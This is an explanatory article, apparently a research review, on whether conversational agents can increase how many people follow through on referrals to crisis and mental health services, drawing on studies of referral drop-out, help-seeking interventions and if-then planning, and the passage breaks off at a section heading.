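# Can conversational agents raise follow-through on referrals to human help?

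## What it means to complete a referral, and why many people do not

A referral is a recommendation to contact a particular person or service outside the current conversation. Doctors refer patients to specialists, and crisis-line counsellors give callers the number of a local clinic. Conversational agents, which are programs that exchange messages or speech with a person, now make referrals too. Scripted agents follow fixed rules and menus, while newer ones run on a large language model, which is trained on very large amounts of text and composes each reply as it goes. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran scripted conversations about suicidal thoughts with 17 such chatbots in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Every chatbot recommended outside help, nearly always in its first reply. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer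 users who express such thoughts to crisis services.

A referral is complete when the referred person reaches the human service, by making the call or attending the first appointment. Hospital studies usually call this linkage. Many referred people never get that far. A conversational agent might raise the share who do by prompting a plan, asking for a commitment, answering an objection, checking back a few days later or making the connection itself.

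Researchers define referrals differently. Nepal and colleagues counted any recommendation to contact someone outside the conversation, including a trusted friend, and even advice to be near another person. This definition works for studying what chatbots write, but less well for studying completion, because clinics record who came, while nobody records whether a user went to sit with a friend.

### From an offer to an attended appointment

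A referral is complete when someone has offered it and the person has accepted it, tried to make contact, reached the service and attended. People drop out at each of these five steps.

If a hypothetical service offers a referral to 100 people and 70% accept, 60% of those make contact (42 people) and 70% of those attend (about 29). None of the three rates looks alarming by itself, but about 71 of the 100 people never attend. The example assumes that everyone who calls gets through. If one caller in ten reached a recorded message and gave up, about 26 people would attend.

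The same arithmetic limits how much any single improvement can help. Adding ten percentage points at one of the three steps raises the total only to about 34 percent, because the losses at the other steps remain. Even that assumes the people gained are as likely as the rest to complete any remaining steps. Someone who says yes only after much persuasion is probably less likely to turn up, so a study that counts only acceptances can make a method look better than it is.

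Services rarely record every step of a referral, but a hospital in Seoul recorded more of them than most. In *Community Aftercare Linkage and Acute Clinical Outcomes*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) traced 975 people who came to its emergency department after a suicide attempt between 2023 and 2025 and survived to discharge. Staff offered them case management, with four routine contacts, up to two more where needed, and then a referral to a community mental health centre. Of these people, 530 (54.4%) accepted the offer, and 213 of them went on to register at a centre. Those 213 were 40.2% of the people who accepted and 21.8% of the whole group.

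The centres confirmed each registration by fax, which is better evidence than a patient's own account. But the hospital had no count of how many people finished the case management or received the referral at the end of it, so it is unclear at which stage the number fell from 530 to 213. Registration also doesn't show that a person attended, and some people who never registered may have kept seeing a psychiatrist they already had.

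Sometimes most of the people eligible for a referral do not accept one. In *Identifying at-risk individuals* and its fuller account, *Identifying at-risk individuals for diseases of despair* (2024), resource navigators screened 1,047 callers and found 690 eligible for at least one referral, of whom 265 accepted one. The referrals covered flu vaccination as well as drug and alcohol use and suicidal thoughts. For suicidal behaviour, 98 callers screened as at risk and navigators gave 48 a referral. People evidently also pass up referrals that carry no stigma, since 568 callers needed a flu vaccine and navigators gave 122 a referral for one.

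The people who drop out early may also differ from those who drop out late. Oldham, Kellett and Miles (2012), in *Interventions to Increase Attendance at Psychotherapy*, describe an earlier study in which poorer patients were more likely to miss the start of therapy or leave within four sessions. Income and status made no difference to whether patients opted in, or to whether they left after the fourth session. An intervention that helps at one stage may therefore have no effect at the next.

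### How many people complete

Homan, Marciniak and colleagues (2026) report in *Effectiveness of brief interventions and contacts after suicide attempt* that only about a third of people receive outpatient treatment after a suicide attempt. They also cite earlier research in which 35% of people attended a follow-up appointment within a week of discharge from hospital and 55% within a month. Because the rate depends so much on the period measured, comparing completion rates from different studies can mislead if the periods differ.

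For psychotherapy, Oldham and colleagues report a 2003 estimate by Hampton-Robb, Qualls and Compton that 40% of referrals, on average, end in "treatment refusal". The term covers all patients who do not attend their assessment, so it includes people who forgot the date as well as those who decided against treatment. Patients who attend a first appointment may still drop out later, and Oldham and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of 123 studies that put this drop-out rate at 46.8%.

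Referral completion is not much better in general medicine. Regenstrief Institute's *Closing the referral loop* (2024) reports that between a third and a half of referral loops between American primary care doctors and specialists are not closed. A loop closes only when the patient has seen the specialist and returned to the first doctor, so some of these patients did see the specialist but did not return. In a mobile primary care programme described in *No Roadblocks* (2026), patients completed 67.6% of 1,475 referrals, about half of which were to specialists. Another 26.8% were approved or authorised but went no further.

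*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (Gould, Munfakh and colleagues, 2012) gives the fullest account of what people do after a crisis call. The Lifeline, a network of American crisis centres, is now the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline (Gould, 2025, *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline*). Interviewers telephoned 654 callers an average of two weeks after a counsellor had given them a referral. Of these, 376 had been suicidal when they called the Lifeline. Overall, 41.9% had followed through on the referral.

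Within that average, 66.7% of callers whom the counsellor referred back to a mental health provider they already knew went, compared with 15.8% of those referred to a new one. Most referrals from a conversational agent are likely to be to new providers, with the user given a telephone number for a place they have never been. For those referrals, the lower figure is the more sensible starting point.

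Among callers referred to a mental health service, 35.0% went to the service the counsellor had named and another 16.6% went to a comparable one, so about half received some care. Counting only visits to the named service would miss a third of the people who got help. Already being in treatment made the largest difference. Of the callers who were in treatment when they called, 76.7% used a service afterwards, compared with 26.1% of those who were not.

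Health insurance mattered too. After the call, 57.4% of insured callers used a mental health service, compared with 40.0% of uninsured callers. These figures can illustrate two measures that recur throughout this research. The difference between two percentages is given in percentage points, here 17.4. An odds ratio is the odds of an outcome in one group divided by the odds in another, with 1 meaning no difference. Among the uninsured, 54 people went and 81 did not, which gives odds of 0.67. Among the insured, 154 went and 114 did not, which gives odds of 1.35. Dividing 0.67 by 1.35 gives an odds ratio of 0.49. Uninsured callers were still about 70% as likely to go as insured callers (40.0 against 57.4), not half as likely. Odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common, and readers often misread them.

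The Lifeline figures are best treated as approximate. The interviewers reached only 52.5% of the callers the centres knew to be eligible, and callers reported their own behaviour. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (2020), a review, rates the study at high risk of bias. People who agree to a follow-up interview may also be more likely to follow up a referral, in which case the true rate was lower. On the other hand, the two-week window would miss callers who followed through later. Gould and colleagues cite their earlier work on pupils whom a school screening had identified as at risk of suicide, in which 70% of the pupils had followed through after two years, but only a quarter of those who sought treatment did so within a month.

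### Four kinds of reason for not going

Gould and colleagues also asked 141 callers who had used no mental health service since the call why they hadn't. Callers could give more than one reason. The study's categories of reasons, together with those in the Seoul records, fit reasonably well into four groups.

Some people see no reason to follow up on a referral, for example because they feel better a few days after calling a crisis line. A reminder to ring the clinic does little for them. The most common reasons among the Lifeline callers, at 53.2%, were thinking that the problem would get better by itself or that they could handle it without treatment. In Seoul, staff recorded low insight or low perceived need for 97 (21.8%) of the 445 patients who declined case management.

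Some people intend to follow up a referral but never do. A woman may mean to call the clinic in her lunch hour, for example, but reach Friday without having called. Psychologists call a decision to act, without a plan for when, where or how, a goal intention. The nearest category in the Lifeline study is "personal barriers", which 31.2% of callers named: they had lost the number, were too busy, or found it too difficult in their circumstances. Of the 195 callers who had used no service, another 43 did not remember the referral, so the interviewers did not ask them about barriers. This suggests that some referrals fail for ordinary reasons. However, nobody had asked the callers at the end of the original call whether they meant to go, so the study cannot show how many had intended to.

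Some people want to go, and may even try, but meet a practical obstacle, such as not having a working phone. Financial barriers stopped 34.0% of the Lifeline callers, and other structural barriers, such as waiting lists, transport or a lack of providers, stopped 26.2%. Eleven callers had already contacted a service and were waiting for it to call back. In the Seoul records, physical or practical limitations accounted for 156 of the 445 refusals (35.1%). Sometimes the fault lies wholly with the service, as when a clinic never receives the paperwork, and even a caller with an excellent plan fails. IHI's *Closing the Loop*, a report on referral management in electronic health records, lists missing information and failed communication among the errors behind incomplete referrals.

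**Active refusal.** A former patient who felt humiliated on a ward may understand what is on offer and still refuse it. Among the Lifeline callers, 30.5% mentioned distrust of mental health providers, bad experiences with them, or the stigma of getting help. The largest group of refusals in Seoul, 192 of 445, was recorded as "psychological burden", which could include fear, shame and exhaustion. *Predictors of not wanting to seek help or information for suicide thoughts* (2025) links such reluctance to agreement with the statement "If I had depression, I would not tell anyone", and to discomfort with the idea of deciding to seek professional help. It notes that some respondents may have learned from experience that asking achieves nothing.

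Help negation is the tendency of people with more severe suicidal thoughts or distress to refuse help, which makes those in the greatest danger the hardest to refer. Gould and colleagues cite several studies that found it, and Nepal and colleagues expect people to refuse a crisis referral at least once. If this tendency is strong, an agent's completion rate will be highest among the users who least need the referral.

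The evidence is less bleak for people who have already reached a service. Among Lifeline callers with a mental health referral, 51.9% of suicidal callers and 51.2% of the others later used a service. Neither depression nor a suicide plan nor an earlier attempt made a significant difference. In Seoul, patients with an earlier attempt were more likely to register at a community centre (odds ratio 1.81, adjusted for other characteristics). These findings do not disprove help negation, because people who ring a crisis line have already sought help, and a study of callers does not include those who refuse all help. A history of attempts is also different from severe distress today. A fair reading is that help negation keeps some people from reaching a service, and that severity predicts little about follow-through among those who do.

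One person can have more than one kind of reason. Counting each category once per caller, the 141 Lifeline callers gave 247 reasons, nearly two each. A man who doubts that he needs a therapist may also be unable to pay for one, so even if an agent convinces him that he needs one, the cost may still stop him.

### Attitudes move more easily than behaviour

If the most common reason people don't go is that they see no need, the natural remedy is to persuade them, and randomised trials have tested programmes that try to do this. In such trials, researchers assign people to groups by chance, so a later difference between the groups that is larger than luck would explain can be attributed to the treatment.

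In *A systematic review of help-seeking interventions*, Gulliver, Griffiths and colleagues (2012) found six such trials on depression, anxiety and general distress. Most of the programmes taught people about mental disorders and their treatment, known as mental health literacy, through videos, seminars, websites or electronic cards. In all five trials that measured attitudes, beliefs or willingness to seek help, at least one of the programmes tested produced an improvement. The effect sizes (d) for these gains ranged from 0.12 to 0.53. An effect size of this kind is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

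Three trials measured whether people went on to seek professional help, and literacy material had no effect on this (d was −0.01 and 0.02 in one trial, for instance). The only trial that measured intentions found no effect on them either. One programme did increase help-seeking, with a d of 0.24 after six weeks. It combined MoodGYM, an online course of cognitive behavioural therapy, with feedback on the user's symptoms and weekly telephone calls. By six months the difference had shrunk to 0.13 and was no longer significant. Two of the reviewers had helped to develop MoodGYM. The outcome measure also counted cognitive behavioural therapy and self-help books as treatments, so part of the gain may come from people reporting the course itself rather than visits to anyone.

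These six trials are not enough to conclude that persuasion does not work. Five of them enrolled people regardless of symptoms, and a healthy student has no reason to visit a therapist, even if a seminar improves their opinion of therapists. Only the MoodGYM trial limited enrollment to people with raised distress.

Later reviews support this second explanation. *Effectiveness of interventions to promote help-seeking for mental health problems* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) pooled 98 studies, not all of them randomised, with 69,208 participants. Programmes increased formal help-seeking among people with or at risk of mental health problems, but not among the general public, children or adolescents. Programmes that worked on motivation had lasting effects. *Interventions to improve children's access to mental health care*, a review of trials with children, reports the same difference between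 those at risk and everyone else. This is mildly encouraging for referral by agents, because the people they refer have usually just described a problem.

*Interventions to improve mental health help-seeking attitudes, intentions and behaviors* (Bora, Biswal and colleagues, 2026), the newest review, covers 54 trials published since December 2016. Significant gains were reported in 10 of 12 trials for attitudes, 19 of 26 for intentions (the abstract gives 17) and 16 of 29 for behaviour. More than half of the newer programmes that aimed at behaviour changed it, a much better record than in 2012. The reviewers interpret the falling proportions as a gap between intention and behaviour, and attribute the successes to programmes that handled finding and booking help for people. In one Indian trial, a lay counsellor held a session in class, and pupils could then see a counsellor at school. Referrals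 rose steeply from a very low level, with an odds ratio of 111.

These counts of significant results give a trial with 24 participants the same weight as one with several hundred thousand, and they leave out how large each effect was. "Behaviour" is also defined loosely. In one of the successful trials, it included requests for electronic resources and regular engagement with posts in a Facebook group. Most of the trials measured only intention or only behaviour, so the difference between 73% of one set and 55% of the other does not show that anybody formed an intention and dropped it.

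*Addressing help-seeking, stigma and risk factors for suicidality in secondary schools* (2024) provides better evidence because it measures both intention to seek help and help received in the same people. It reports a trial of HEYLiFE, a suicide prevention programme for secondary schools. At the later follow-up, pupils in the programme had 1.53 times the odds of a strong intention to seek help that control pupils had, mainly because intention had fallen in the control group. For professional help actually received, the odds ratio was 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) from 0.48 to 1.36. That range is compatible with a moderate benefit or with harm. The trial does show that stronger measured intention does not guarantee more care, so an evaluation that asks an agent's users whether they now plan to call someone could mistake intention for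 follow-through.

Efforts to raise attendance work better once a person has a place to go. Oldham and colleagues pooled 33 randomised trials of ways to get adults to start psychotherapy or stay in it, including only studies that recorded attendance objectively. The average effect was d = 0.38, and was similar for starting (0.37) and staying (0.39). The most effective methods included offering a choice of appointment time or therapist, sending reminders, and talking with people about their motivation. An agent could in principle do several of these.

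### The argument for giving the task to an agent

The case for having a conversational agent prompt plans or ask for commitments rests on four premises:

1. Many referred people mean to go and do not.
2. Plans or commitments turn such intentions into action.
3. An agent can deliver them.
4. The people whom agents refer resemble the people in the trials.

Completion rates show how many people fail to arrive, not how many of them meant to go, and the Lifeline interviews show that many never thought they needed to. Oldham and colleagues claim only that intending to attend does not guarantee attending, which is surely right. But the number of non-completers who intended to go limits what planning can achieve. In the invented service above, 71 people in 100 did not complete. Suppose that 30% of them, about 21 people, had meant to go, and that a planning prompt led a fifth of those to complete.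 Completion would rise by about four percentage points, from 29% to 33%. That gain would be well worth having from a message that costs almost nothing, but most people would still not complete, and a small trial would probably miss the difference.

The premise about plans and commitments concerns human psychology, so whether it is true does not depend on software. The help-seeking programmes in the reviews by Gulliver, Xu and their colleagues mostly taught people about disorders or tried to reduce stigma. Their weak effect on behaviour is evidence against education as a remedy, but planning remains largely untested.

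Any program can send a planning prompt such as "When will you call?", but it is an open question whether a promise typed to a program feels as binding as one made to a person. Someone who tells a nurse that she will call on Tuesday may feel bound by it partly because the nurse will know if she does not. An agent also has to recognise why a user has not completed the referral, because a planning prompt is at best useless to someone who cannot pay or has just refused.

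Resemblance to the people in the trials is the hardest of the four to achieve. Patients in attendance trials typically have an appointment already, and Lifeline callers had already phoned a stranger. Someone who describes suicidal thoughts to a chatbot has done neither, and may have chosen the chatbot to avoid doing so. Nepal and colleagues point to evidence that people's intentions to seek help from chatbots for suicidal thoughts are largely unrelated to their intentions to seek it from other people. If that holds widely, many of an agent's users will have no intention of seeking help from a person, and a method that helps people act on their intentions will not work for them.

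## If-then plans: how they work and what the meta-analyses find

The case for having an agent prompt users to make plans depends on the claim that planning helps people act on their intentions. Psychologists have tested that claim in hundreds of experiments, mostly with implementation intentions. These are if-then plans that tie a specific situation to a specific action, for example "If it is Tuesday at nine, then I will ring the clinic". Peter Gollwitzer, a social psychologist, introduced the idea in 1993. Such plans help on average, but the estimated benefit has shrunk as the evidence has grown, and very few of the tests involve people seeking help.

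### Intentions, plans and reminders

A goal intention, such as "I intend to see someone about my drinking", doesn't specify when, where or how to act. Gollwitzer and Sheeran's *Implementation Intentions* cites a review of health behaviours such as exercise and cancer screening, which found that people acted on their good intentions only 53% of the time. Strengthening the intention helps less than surveys would suggest. In surveys, intentions account for 28% of the variation in what people later do, but in experiments that succeeded in changing intentions, the change accounted for only about 3%. The survey figure is presumably higher because some things, such as having seen a therapist before, make people more likely both to intend to go and to go.

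Gollwitzer and Sheeran describe three ways people fail to get started: they forget, they miss the moment, or they have second thoughts when the moment comes. In one study, 70% of the women who had meant to examine their breasts but didn't said they forgot. Similarly, someone who means to ring a clinic might remember only after it has closed, or might pick up the phone and then decide to leave it until next week.

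A reminder deals with forgetting, but it comes from outside, usually at a time someone else has chosen, and the person still has to decide what to do. An implementation intention is held in the person's own memory, and its cue is something they will encounter anyway, such as parking the car at work. This matters for a conversational agent that cannot contact the user after the chat ends. The two also combine well, since a text message on Tuesday morning can serve as the "if" part of a plan.

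People may answer a planning prompt with a full if-then plan, only a time, or nothing useful, so sending the prompt does not guarantee that they form an implementation intention.

If-then plans are of little use to someone who has not decided to go. *Changing Behavior Using the Model of Action Phases* (Keller, Gollwitzer and Sheeran, 2020) divides the pursuit of a goal into weighing the options, planning, acting and looking back on the result. People who are still weighing the options need reasons to act before they need a method. Most of the Lifeline callers who saw no need for treatment had not reached the planning stage.

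### Noticing the moment and starting to act

The first of two proposed mechanisms is that naming a situation in advance makes people quicker to notice it. In an experiment that Gollwitzer and Sheeran describe, some participants formed an if-then plan to collect a coupon and others formed only the goal of collecting it. The planners were faster to recognise words connected with the coupon's location, such as "corridor", and more of them later collected it. The effect is partly involuntary. According to Bieleke, Keller and Gollwitzer (2021), in *If-then planning*, people attend to the situation in their plan even when this makes them worse at their current task.

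The second mechanism is that people start the planned action with little deliberation once the situation arises, because they have already decided what to do. Gollwitzer calls this strategic automaticity. If he is right, planners should start quickly, even when distracted. Sheeran, Webb and Gollwitzer cite experiments that tested this by giving people a second task or by recruiting people whose attention was already under strain, including people with schizophrenia and people in withdrawal from heroin. The plans worked just as well under these conditions. This is encouraging for referrals, because someone in distress has little attention to spare.

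However, the actions in these experiments were often tiny, such as pressing a key when a number appeared. Ringing a clinic starts with a small action but then continues for ten minutes, with questions to answer and perhaps a wait on hold. An if-then plan may lead a person to dial automatically, but they have to manage the rest of the call deliberately.

Three experiments with 240 students, which Bieleke and colleagues review, suggest when if-then plans help people persist with an unpleasant action. Students had to pick a matching card as fast as possible, but picking the card that appeared first brought a penalty. When the penalty was a burst of noise, students with only a goal went from choosing that card 73.6% of the time in the first quarter of the experiment to 60.2% in the last, while students with an if-then plan barely changed (72.4% to 70.0%). Results were similar when the penalty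 was repeated key presses. When the penalty was losing money, students with a plan also chose the card less often, and their rate fell further than the others', from 72.1% to 30.5%. Bieleke and colleagues find this reassuring because it means that plans do not lock people into actions that have stopped making sense. By analogy, a plan might help a caller stay on hold, but it probably would not keep them going if they could not afford the fee.

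People with plans also seem to persist when something blocks them. Gollwitzer and Sheeran describe another experiment, in which participants tried to visit a website that the researchers had taken offline. Those with if-then plans tried more times to reach it than those with only the goal. People following up a referral may meet a similar obstacle, such as a busy phone line.

### Three plans for ringing a clinic

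A weak plan might be "If I get some time this week, then I will sort out the clinic". It follows the if-then form but names no recognisable situation, and "sort out" could mean ringing, looking up the address or asking a friend. The person still has to decide when to act and what to do. According to Gollwitzer and Sheeran, someone with a plan this vague seems no better off than someone with only the goal.

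A well-formed if-then plan would be "If it is Tuesday and I have just parked at work, then I will ring the clinic from the car and ask for a first appointment". The cue is hard to miss and the action is a single call. The plan must also be feasible. If the clinic opens at ten and the person parks at half past eight, the plan will fail however well they remember it. An agent could check the opening hours before helping someone choose a time.

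The "if" part can also name a feeling. Gollwitzer and Sheeran report that when people missed a first psychotherapy appointment they had strongly intended to attend, the main reason was that they expected to feel ashamed or embarrassed. A plan for this might be "If I feel nervous when I pick up the phone, then I will tell myself that this is understandable and press call".

Toli, Webb and Hardy (2015), in *Does Forming Implementation Intentions Help People with Mental Health Problems*, recommend this kind of accepting response and advise against plans to ignore the feeling, which may make it come back more strongly. The evidence they cite for this rebound comes from eating habits, but one of Gollwitzer and Sheeran's model plans is for dieters to ignore thoughts of a favourite snack. So it is unclear whether the advice holds for food, and it has not been tested with nervous callers. Still,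 telling someone that nerves are understandable seems unlikely to do harm.

### The 2006 estimate

In a typical experiment, as Keller and colleagues describe it, one group adopts a goal, and another adopts the same goal and also plans when, where and how to act on it. Any difference between them should come from the plan, because both groups have the same goal. A third group often gets only information about the task.

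Gollwitzer and Sheeran's 2006 meta-analysis, *Implementation Intentions and Goal Achievement*, pooled 94 such tests with more than 8,000 participants in all and found an average effect of d = 0.65. If results follow a bell curve, this means the average person with a plan did better than about 74% of the people without one. The average effect was d = 0.61 for problems with getting started, which are the most relevant to making a phone call.

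The comparison group makes this figure more impressive. *Promoting the translation of intentions into action by implementation intentions* points out that most of the 94 tests compared planners with people who had formed a goal intention, which already helps to some extent, so the plans had to add to that benefit.

Self-reporting may have helped to raise the average effect. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* cites a separate review of planning and health behaviour, in which effects ranged from 0.14 to 0.37 when researchers measured the behaviour objectively and from 0.19 to 0.77 when participants reported it themselves. People who have just written a plan may not like to admit that they ignored it. Clinics record who attended, so the objective range is the better guide for referrals.

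### People with mental health problems

If-then plans also appear to help people with a psychiatric diagnosis or high scores on a clinical questionnaire. Toli and colleagues found an average effect of d = 0.99 across 28 tests with 1,636 participants, after excluding one extreme result. Plans might have helped these people less, because anxiety, depression and schizophrenia are associated with poorer memory and planning, which people need to recognise an opportunity and act on it. But people who struggle to act on their intentions may also gain the most from having a cue prompt them.

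That is far larger than the 2006 average, but there are good reasons not to rely on it. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.40 to 1.60. The biggest effects came from very small experiments on attention and self-control, often with children who had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder; one found d = 3.99 with 17 children. Tests with more than 35 people in each group averaged 0.27, compared with 1.07 for smaller tests, although the difference was not statistically significant.

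The average of 0.99 is also hard to reconcile with the 28 individual effects that the reviewers list. Weighting those effects by number of participants gives an average of about 0.48, and weighting them equally gives 0.74. Pooling methods that allow for real differences between studies normally produce a figure between those two, so 0.99 is probably too high even as a summary of these tests.

Only three of the 28 tests measured attendance at a service. Two came from a single thesis on a substance misuse service (d = 0.08 and 0.19) and one from a trial with people referred for psychotherapy (d = 0.26). Their average effect, weighted by participants, is small, at about 0.21. These three tests are the closest to a referral and have the largest samples, with 634 of the 1,636 participants. In all three, people already had a referral to a particular service, and none measured whether someone made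 a first call for help after a conversation about how they felt.

### What 642 tests found, and the problem of missing studies

*The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025) is the largest meta-analysis so far, covering 642 tests. It found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on whether the outcome was something people thought, felt or did. The overall average was 0.36 (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.40), according to *Implementation Intentions*, a glossary entry from The Behavioral Scientist. The average for behaviour was the lowest, at 0.27, and it is more relevant here than the overall average because completing a referral is a behaviour.

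Even 0.27 may be too high because of publication bias. Researchers are more likely to write up a study that found an effect, and journals are more likely to accept it, so the published studies tend to overstate the effect. Small studies distort the average most. Suppose the true effect is 0.15 and many teams each run an experiment with 25 people per group. A result from one of these experiments reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance only if the measured effect is at least about 0.57, almost four times the true effect. If only the significant results in favour of planning are published, every published study will exaggerate the effect by at least that much, even if all the researchers are honest. A trial with 1,000 people per group can detect an effect as small as 0.09, so its published results will be much closer to the truth.

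Reviewers can check for signs of publication bias by looking at how study results scatter. Without bias, small studies should scatter widely on both sides of the average, and large ones should cluster around it. If small studies with low or negative results are missing, the scatter is lopsided. Toli and colleagues found this lopsided pattern in their data. They attributed it to a few small studies with large effects rather than to missing studies, and noted that published and unpublished tests did not differ significantly (1.11 against 0.70). But with only six unpublished tests, that comparison could easily miss a real difference.

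Sheeran and colleagues tried two corrections for missing results, both reported in The Behavioral Scientist. Trim-and-fill, which adds imaginary studies until the scatter is symmetrical, hardly changed the average, from 0.36 to 0.35. Robust Bayesian meta-analysis lowered it to 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.08 to 0.22. This method fits many models of how results might have gone missing, including some in which significant results are more likely to be published, and gives more weight to the models that fit the data better. The estimate falls because, under the models that fit best, low results are missing, and accounting for them lowers the average.

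The corrected figure is also uncertain, because small studies sometimes find bigger effects for legitimate reasons, and a statistical correction cannot fully separate these from bias. For example, a researcher may have sat with each participant until the plan was a good one. Still, the interval excludes zero, so planning appears to have a real effect, though probably one considerably smaller than the 2006 figure.

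The estimate of 0.15 pools all types of outcome. Nobody appears to have published a corrected figure for behaviour alone. If bias inflated the behavioural results in the same proportion as the rest, the corrected effect on behaviour would be about 0.11. That is only a guess, but it shows that the effect on behaviour could be smaller than 0.15.

### What makes plans work better

Sheeran and colleagues found larger effects when plans used the if-then format, when people were highly motivated to reach the goal, and when they rehearsed the plan. According to Yu-kai Chou's *Implementation Intentions*, a guide for product designers that draws on the paper, if-then plans had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.29 for plans in other formats, and rehearsed plans averaged 0.45, compared with 0.33 for unrehearsed ones.

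These comparisons are between studies, and studies that ask people to rehearse may differ in other ways, such as being more careful in general. Gollwitzer and Sheeran also describe an experiment that tested wording directly. Participants each chose a time on Wednesday mornings to do arithmetic tasks on a computer. One group completed the sentence "I will perform as many arithmetic tasks as possible each Wednesday at" with their chosen time. The other group put the same information into an if-then sentence, and started much closer to the time they had chosen. But the experiment measured punctuality, and a person can follow through on a referral even if they call the clinic two hours later than planned.

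An agent can easily turn "Tuesday morning, I suppose" into an if-then sentence and ask the user to confirm it. It can also ask the user to repeat the plan or picture the moment. Who writes the plan may not matter much. Chou reports that Sheeran and colleagues found no advantage for plans built around cues people chose themselves, and that in a trial on cutting down drinking, ready-made plans did about as well as people's own. An agent could therefore suggest a draft, though only the user knows when they will be alone with a phone.

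Motivation is much harder for an agent to supply. Gollwitzer and Sheeran note that people with no intention of pursuing a goal are unlikely to write an adequate plan even when asked. They also cite a study in which plans helped more with projects that matched people's own interests than with projects they took on under outside pressure. This is a problem for chatbot referrals, because a user who agrees to ring a crisis line mainly to move the conversation on has the wrong kind of motivation, even if they type a good if-then plan.

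A plan also adds little when there are few obstacles, because a decision may be enough. Gollwitzer and Sheeran therefore recommend plans particularly for people who find it hard to act on their goals. However, Toli and colleagues cite evidence that planning can backfire among people who are highly perfectionistic. Designers might consider this before having an agent ask every user for a plan.

### From effect sizes to completion rates

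An effect size in standard deviations does not tell a clinic how many more people will attend. A standard formula converts it into an odds ratio:

log odds ratio = d × π/√3, or about 1.81 × d

The formula assumes that everyone has some hidden tendency to act, and that people whose tendency is above a threshold complete the referral. If these tendencies follow a logistic distribution, which looks much like the normal bell curve, then raising everyone's tendency by d standard deviations adds d × π/√3 to the logarithm of the odds of completing the referral.

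If 40% of people complete a referral, the odds of completion are 0.40/0.60, or 0.667. For d = 0.27, the log odds ratio is 0.27 × 1.81 = 0.49, which makes the odds ratio 1.63. Multiplying 0.667 by 1.63 gives new odds of 1.09, which is a completion rate of 1.09/2.09, or 52%. The table gives the results for the main estimates. Its last column uses a baseline of 15.8%, the share of Lifeline callers who followed through on a referral to a new provider.

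| Estimate | d | Odds ratio | Completion, from 40% | Completion, from 15.8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 average | 0.65 | 3.25 | 68% | 38% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes | 0.36 | 1.92 | 56% | 27% |
| 642 tests, behaviour only | 0.27 | 1.63 | 52% | 23% |
| 642 tests, all outcomes, corrected for bias | 0.15 | 1.31 | 47% | 20% |

The expected benefit depends heavily on which estimate is used. If 40% of people would complete a referral without a plan, an effect size of 0.65 would mean one more completed referral for every three or four people who made one. An effect size of 0.15 would mean one more for about every 15 people, or about every 25 if only 15.8% would have gone anyway. A trial would need roughly 860 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise, from 40% to 47%.

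### Why the figures may not carry over to referrals

The conversion assumes that the experimental effect applies to everyone who receives a referral. Participants in planning experiments have usually adopted the goal they are planning for, because the researchers ask them to or because they volunteered for a study about it. Many people who receive a referral have not decided to follow through on it, so their average gain is likely to be smaller.

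The participants also wrote the plan when researchers asked them to, whereas a chatbot user can ignore the question, change the subject or close the window. Counting only people who answer the prompt will show a larger effect than counting everyone who received it, but the larger figure would be misleading because those who answer are probably more motivated.

Another difficulty is that much of the research concerns actions that people control themselves, such as exercising, eating fruit or finishing a task on a computer. Following through on a referral also depends on someone being available to help, and Toli and colleagues list a lack of resources or opportunity among the reasons intentions fail.

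Finally, a plan usually covers one step, and a referral has several. In the invented service from the previous section, if a plan for the phone call had an effect of 0.27, the share who make contact after accepting would rise from 60% to 71%. The number of the original 100 who attend would rise from about 29 to about 35 at best. Getting them to the appointment would take a second plan, which they could not make until the clinic had given them a date, and the conversation with the agent may have ended long before then.

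## Planning prompts tested on real appointments and health actions

Researchers have also tested planning prompts in clinics, workplaces and pharmacies, where records show who turned up. The gains range from 23 percentage points in a small trial of cervical screening to less than one point in trials with about a million people each. Differences in who received the prompt and what the comparison group received probably explain much of that range.

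### First appointments and a group course

The trial closest to a referral is Sheeran, Aubrey and Kellett (2007), which Oldham and colleagues include in their meta-analysis. The researchers mailed a short questionnaire to 390 British patients who were due to attend a first psychotherapy appointment. For about half of them, the questionnaire included an if-then plan for handling unpleasant feelings about going. Of the patients with the plan, 75% attended, compared with 63% of the others. That is about one more attendance for every eight plans, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 3 to 21 percentage points.

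These patients already had an appointment, so the plan did not have to get anyone to ring a stranger.

Avishai, Oldham and Kellett (2018), in *Sustaining Attendance at a Mental Health Service*, tried a similar method with 82 people in a poor part of northern England. Doctors had referred them for problems such as anxiety and depression, and they had opted into Stress Control, a course of five weekly talks based on cognitive behavioural therapy. Two weeks before the course began, the researchers posted everyone a questionnaire about attending. For 37 people, it ended with a ready-made plan: if they felt concerned about the classes, they would ignore the feeling and tell themselves that they only had to listen to a talk. The researchers asked them to read the plan three times and repeat it silently. The other 45 received the questionnaire without the plan.

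In the planning group, 13 people (35.1%) completed the full course, compared with 5 (11.1%) in the control group. The average number of sessions was 2.84 with the plan and 1.62 without it.

The first session matters most for a referral, but the result for that session is much less certain. Attendance was 62.2% with the plan and 48.9% without it. That gap is about as large as the one in the 2007 trial, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance. Attendance also varied erratically between sessions. In the planning group, more people came to the fifth session (62.2%) than to the fourth (43.2%), which is hard to explain except as noise in a small sample.

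Only 45.1% of the questionnaires came back, so many people may never have read the plan. Avishai and colleagues used an intention-to-treat analysis, which keeps everyone in their randomly assigned group, whatever they did afterwards. The result therefore estimates the effect of posting the plan, which is what a clinic needs to know.

The plan told people to ignore a feeling, which Toli and colleagues advise against, but attendance rose in this trial. Perhaps the second half of the plan, which made the class sound less threatening, caused most of the increase.

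Both groups received the questionnaire, so the trial measures the effect of the plan but not of the questionnaire. Avishai and colleagues suggest that questions about attendance may have encouraged the control group to come, but Oldham and colleagues include a trial in which a pre-assessment questionnaire seemed to lower attendance (d = −0.26). A clinic that starts posting a questionnaire with a plan at the end might therefore gain more or less than these trials suggest. Kellett worked on both planning trials, so replication by an unconnected team would be useful.

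### How planning compares with reminders, choice and preparation

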